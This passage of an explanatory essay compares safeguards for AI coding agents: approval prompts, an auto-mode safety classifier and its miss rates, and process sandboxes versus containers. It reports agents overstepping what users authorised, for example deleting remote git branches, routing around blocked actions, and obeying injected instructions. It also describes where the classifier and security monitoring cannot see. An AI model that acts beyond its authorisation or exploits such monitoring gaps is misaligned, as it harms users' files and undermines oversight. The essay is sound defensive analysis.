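A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97 of every 100 were harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic paid for, in which 1,053 professional testers each saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than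 most developers. But developers would still have to refuse dangerous commands several times as often as the testers did for approval prompts to be a reliable barrier.

Caring about security doesn't seem to make developers much more careful when they approve an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers of systems whose failure could injure someone reported approving six of the seven types of action in the survey less carefully than other developers did.

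Approval prompts don't always protect users' files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had told the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information, for example by showing the command `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do.

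Many users stop answering prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on tasks that contained planted attacks. Letting the agents skip confirmations raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 29.2% to 95.6%. The trials were automated, so the lower figure doesn't show how well a tired person would have done, but the increase suggests that turning off prompts without replacing them with another safeguard is a bad idea.

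### What the classifier misses

Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read, so text in them can't directly influence its decisions. It also doesn't review edits to files inside the project.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 "overeager" ones, where the agent tried to help but exceeded what the user had authorised. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed about 17% of the overeager ones.

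If an agent attempts ten overeager actions and the classifier has an independent 83% chance of catching each, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84, or about 84%.

These ten are overeager actions, not ordinary commands, and could take months to accumulate. The 17% is also rough because it represents only about nine missed actions. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, which would put the chance of at least one miss in ten between 61% and 97%.

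The misses probably aren't independent either. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, if a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Someone who often gives vague instructions is therefore likely to get more misses than someone who says exactly what the agent may change.

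An independent stress test supports this. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the researchers deliberately wrote tasks that left unclear what the agent was allowed to touch. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went too far. Some of these were project edits, which the classifier never reviews, but it also missed about 70% of the overreaching actions it did review. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, where the commands were plainly dangerous, it blocked 89%. The classifier is much better at recognising an obviously bad command than at working out what a vague request permits.

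Auto mode can also miss effects that a command hides. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project by running a compiled tool. Auto mode allowed the command, but the tool also replaced one of the project's source files with a comment. The paper's alternative runs each command in a sandbox first and shows the approving model what changed, which adds about half a second to each command it allows. In this case, the model was shown the overwritten file and blocked the command.

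A container limits what a harmful action can reach if the classifier misses it, though it doesn't improve the classifier. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. In its guide to sandboxes, however, Anthropic treats isolation as optional for auto mode, while telling users always to isolate an agent that runs with no permission checks.

### What Anthropic's figures can't show

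Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the company's operating-system sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The figure matches the calculation above only by coincidence.

A reduction in approval prompts measures only how much less often users are interrupted, since a sandbox that allowed everything would reduce prompts by 100%. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if the sandbox is correctly configured.

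One of Anthropic's comparisons, of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, comes closer to measuring harm. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. A model graded the harm, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The true effect of auto mode could be larger or smaller than this gap.

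Counting blocked actions doesn't solve this. A deleted branch may be easy to restore, in which case blocking the deletion prevented little harm. An agent may also find another way to do what the classifier just blocked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for alternative routes when they are denied permission.

None of these figures compares agents in containers with agents outside them. The case for a container is that it makes some actions impossible, such as reading a login that isn't stored inside it. Nobody knows how many losses this has prevented in practice.

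### Limits on each command

Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock, argue for narrower limits than a single container can set for a whole session. Installing a JavaScript project's packages with `npm install` requires network access and permission to write to the `node_modules` folder, but the tests that follow need neither. If one container has to allow both steps, a malicious package can still use the network when the tests run it. Sandlock gives each command or stage its own limits, so it can also separate reading hostile documents from network access.

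Agents decide what to run as they go, so a user can't write limits for every command beforehand. Sandlock therefore lets the program that runs the agent tighten the limits during the work, for example by cutting off the network when the tests start. The protection comes from the network limit. Wang and Zheng warn that recognising a command by its name is not itself a barrier, because hostile code can rename a program.

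They measured Sandlock on a six-core Linux workstation. Redis, in the second and third rows, is a database that keeps its data in memory:

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 260 ms |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 57,000 |
| Time within which 99% of Redis requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About 1.5 ms |
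| Sending a short message and getting a reply, with Sandlock checking each destination | 0.020 ms | 0.055 ms | 0.019 ms |

Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the trivial command, but that figure applies only when every command starts a new container. Over 200 commands, Sandlock adds about a second and new containers add almost a minute. A container kept for the whole session starts only once, which adds about a quarter of a second. The agent often waits longer than that for its model between commands.

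Speed is therefore a weak argument against keeping one container for a whole session, but a good one against starting a new container for each command. Sandlock's narrower rights are a better argument for it than its speed. Container users can get some of the same benefit by installing packages in one container and running the code in another, as in the reproduction of SharpZO.

The developers took these measurements themselves on one machine and call them preliminary. The August release of Sandlock (2026) runs only on Linux and by default needs kernel 6.12 or later, though it can run on older kernels with some protections reduced or turned off. Its memory limit is good enough for buggy code, but Wang and Zheng say that control groups, which containers use, are stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine. They also recommend a microVM where hostile users share a machine.

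### What a container adds

Limits on commands don't cover other parts of an agent, such as tool servers. Sandlock can restrict each call to a tool server, but someone has to set that up for every server. If the whole agent runs in a container, any local tool server the user adds later automatically runs inside it too.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime can also enclose the whole agent, and Anthropic rates the effort as low, so coverage alone doesn't justify a container. But the runtime is still a research preview. By default it limits writes and network access, so users have to add rules to hide private files. Forgetting one of these rules exposes a file without anyone noticing, whereas a container starts out almost empty, so forgetting to add a file only breaks the task, which the user notices.

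Containers are also better at giving everyone the same environment. Process sandboxes such as Sandlock, Bubblewrap and Landlock run the software already on the machine, so an agent's fix may work on one person's laptop and fail on a colleague's because they have different versions of a library. A team can avoid most of these differences by storing a development container's definition with its project, though Anthropic points out that developers can still start Claude Code outside the container.

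Being able to throw away the whole environment matters most when the agent has to install a lot of software. To fix one test, it might add a compiler, a database and a dozen packages, and removing these from a laptop by hand is tedious and easy to get wrong. Deleting a container removes them all at once. Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes so the user can inspect and discard them. That works well for a single risky command, but it doesn't provide a compiler that the laptop lacks.

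### Jobs for which a container adds little

Suppose an agent works only through remote accounts, answering customers' emails and updating their records through the company's web services. It runs no commands and opens no local files. A container would not stop it from deleting the wrong customer's record, because the request leaves as permitted traffic and the deletion happens on someone else's server.

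Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing and running applications, argues that "sandbox" means little for agents that act through web services, because a company can secure those services with its existing access rules. That seems right as long as the agent can't also run code. For example, the company might give the agent an account that can edit records but not delete them, and require a person to approve refunds. If the agent later gets a tool for running Python, that tool should run in a container.

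Coding agents can cause the same kind of harm. In one incident Anthropic recorded, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches on a remote git server. A container holding the same git login would have allowed the deletion. Auto mode's classifier is designed to block such deletions, so it is more useful here than the container.

**A reviewed project with no secrets or outside content.** If people have read the code and the agent doesn't use the web or install anything, an attacker has no obvious way to reach the agent. The main remaining danger is a mistake, such as deleting a folder outside the project. A process sandbox that allows writing only inside the project prevents this and takes much less time to set up than a container. Few projects stay in this category for long, because installing a new package or reading a stranger's bug report exposes the agent to outside content.

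Some tasks need most of the user's files. An agent sorting ten years of documents, for example, needs access to all of them. If the user mounts the whole home directory as writable, a container protects little beyond the operating system and the installed programs.

It is safer to mount the files read-only and ask the agent for a list of proposed moves and deletions. The user can then check the list and have a simple script carry it out. People seem to read plans like this more carefully than they read single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, although plans may also give them more to disagree with. The user still needs a backup that the agent can't reach, because nobody will check thousands of file names perfectly.

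### Set-up time and broken tools

Setting up a first container with a network allowlist and a credential proxy probably takes an afternoon, while copying a colleague's takes minutes. After that, the container needs ongoing upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. For example, someone may have to change the container's settings before the agent can use a database on the host, a new package server or the user's logged-in browser.

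Zhu and colleagues measured how much useful work such restrictions prevent. Isolating the agents from the network reduced the share of successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but task completion fell by 24.5 percentage points. Read-only mode reduced successful attacks from 8.3% to 0.8%, and task completion fell by 34 points. Blocking a list of dangerous commands also reduced successful attacks, and the agents completed slightly more tasks.

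The researchers tested the agents' own security settings, using one model and 23 programming tasks. A container with the same limits would presumably break many of the same tasks. Fewer should break if the user works out what a task needs and allows only that, but this takes most of the set-up time.

When tools break too often in a container, people start working outside it. Anthropic did this to some extent when it moved Cowork's local tool servers out of the virtual machine. It moved them partly because updates to the virtual machine caused problems with the software the servers depended on, and servers that had to talk to programs on the user's computer didn't work there at all. The move fixed these problems, but the virtual machine no longer isolated those servers.

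### Security software that can't see inside

Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to monitor running programs for signs of an attack and alert the security team. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. Anthropic explained that the virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked the monitoring. All of Claude's work appeared in the security software as one opaque program.

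Anthropic currently lets administrators export logs, which it acknowledges isn't the same as live monitoring. If an injected instruction makes the agent upload files on a Friday evening, the logs may help the company work out on Monday what it lost, but they won't alert anyone in time to stop the upload.

An ordinary container on a Linux machine hides much less, because its programs run on the host's kernel, where the host's security software can usually see them. On a Mac, containers run inside a virtual machine, so the security software may be unable to see inside them, as with Cowork. A proxy outside the container can record every request the agent makes and raise an alert when it blocks one, but it can't show which files the agent read or deleted inside the container. A company that has to monitor file activity as it happens also needs monitoring software inside the container or virtual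 machine, and has to prevent the agent from controlling that software.
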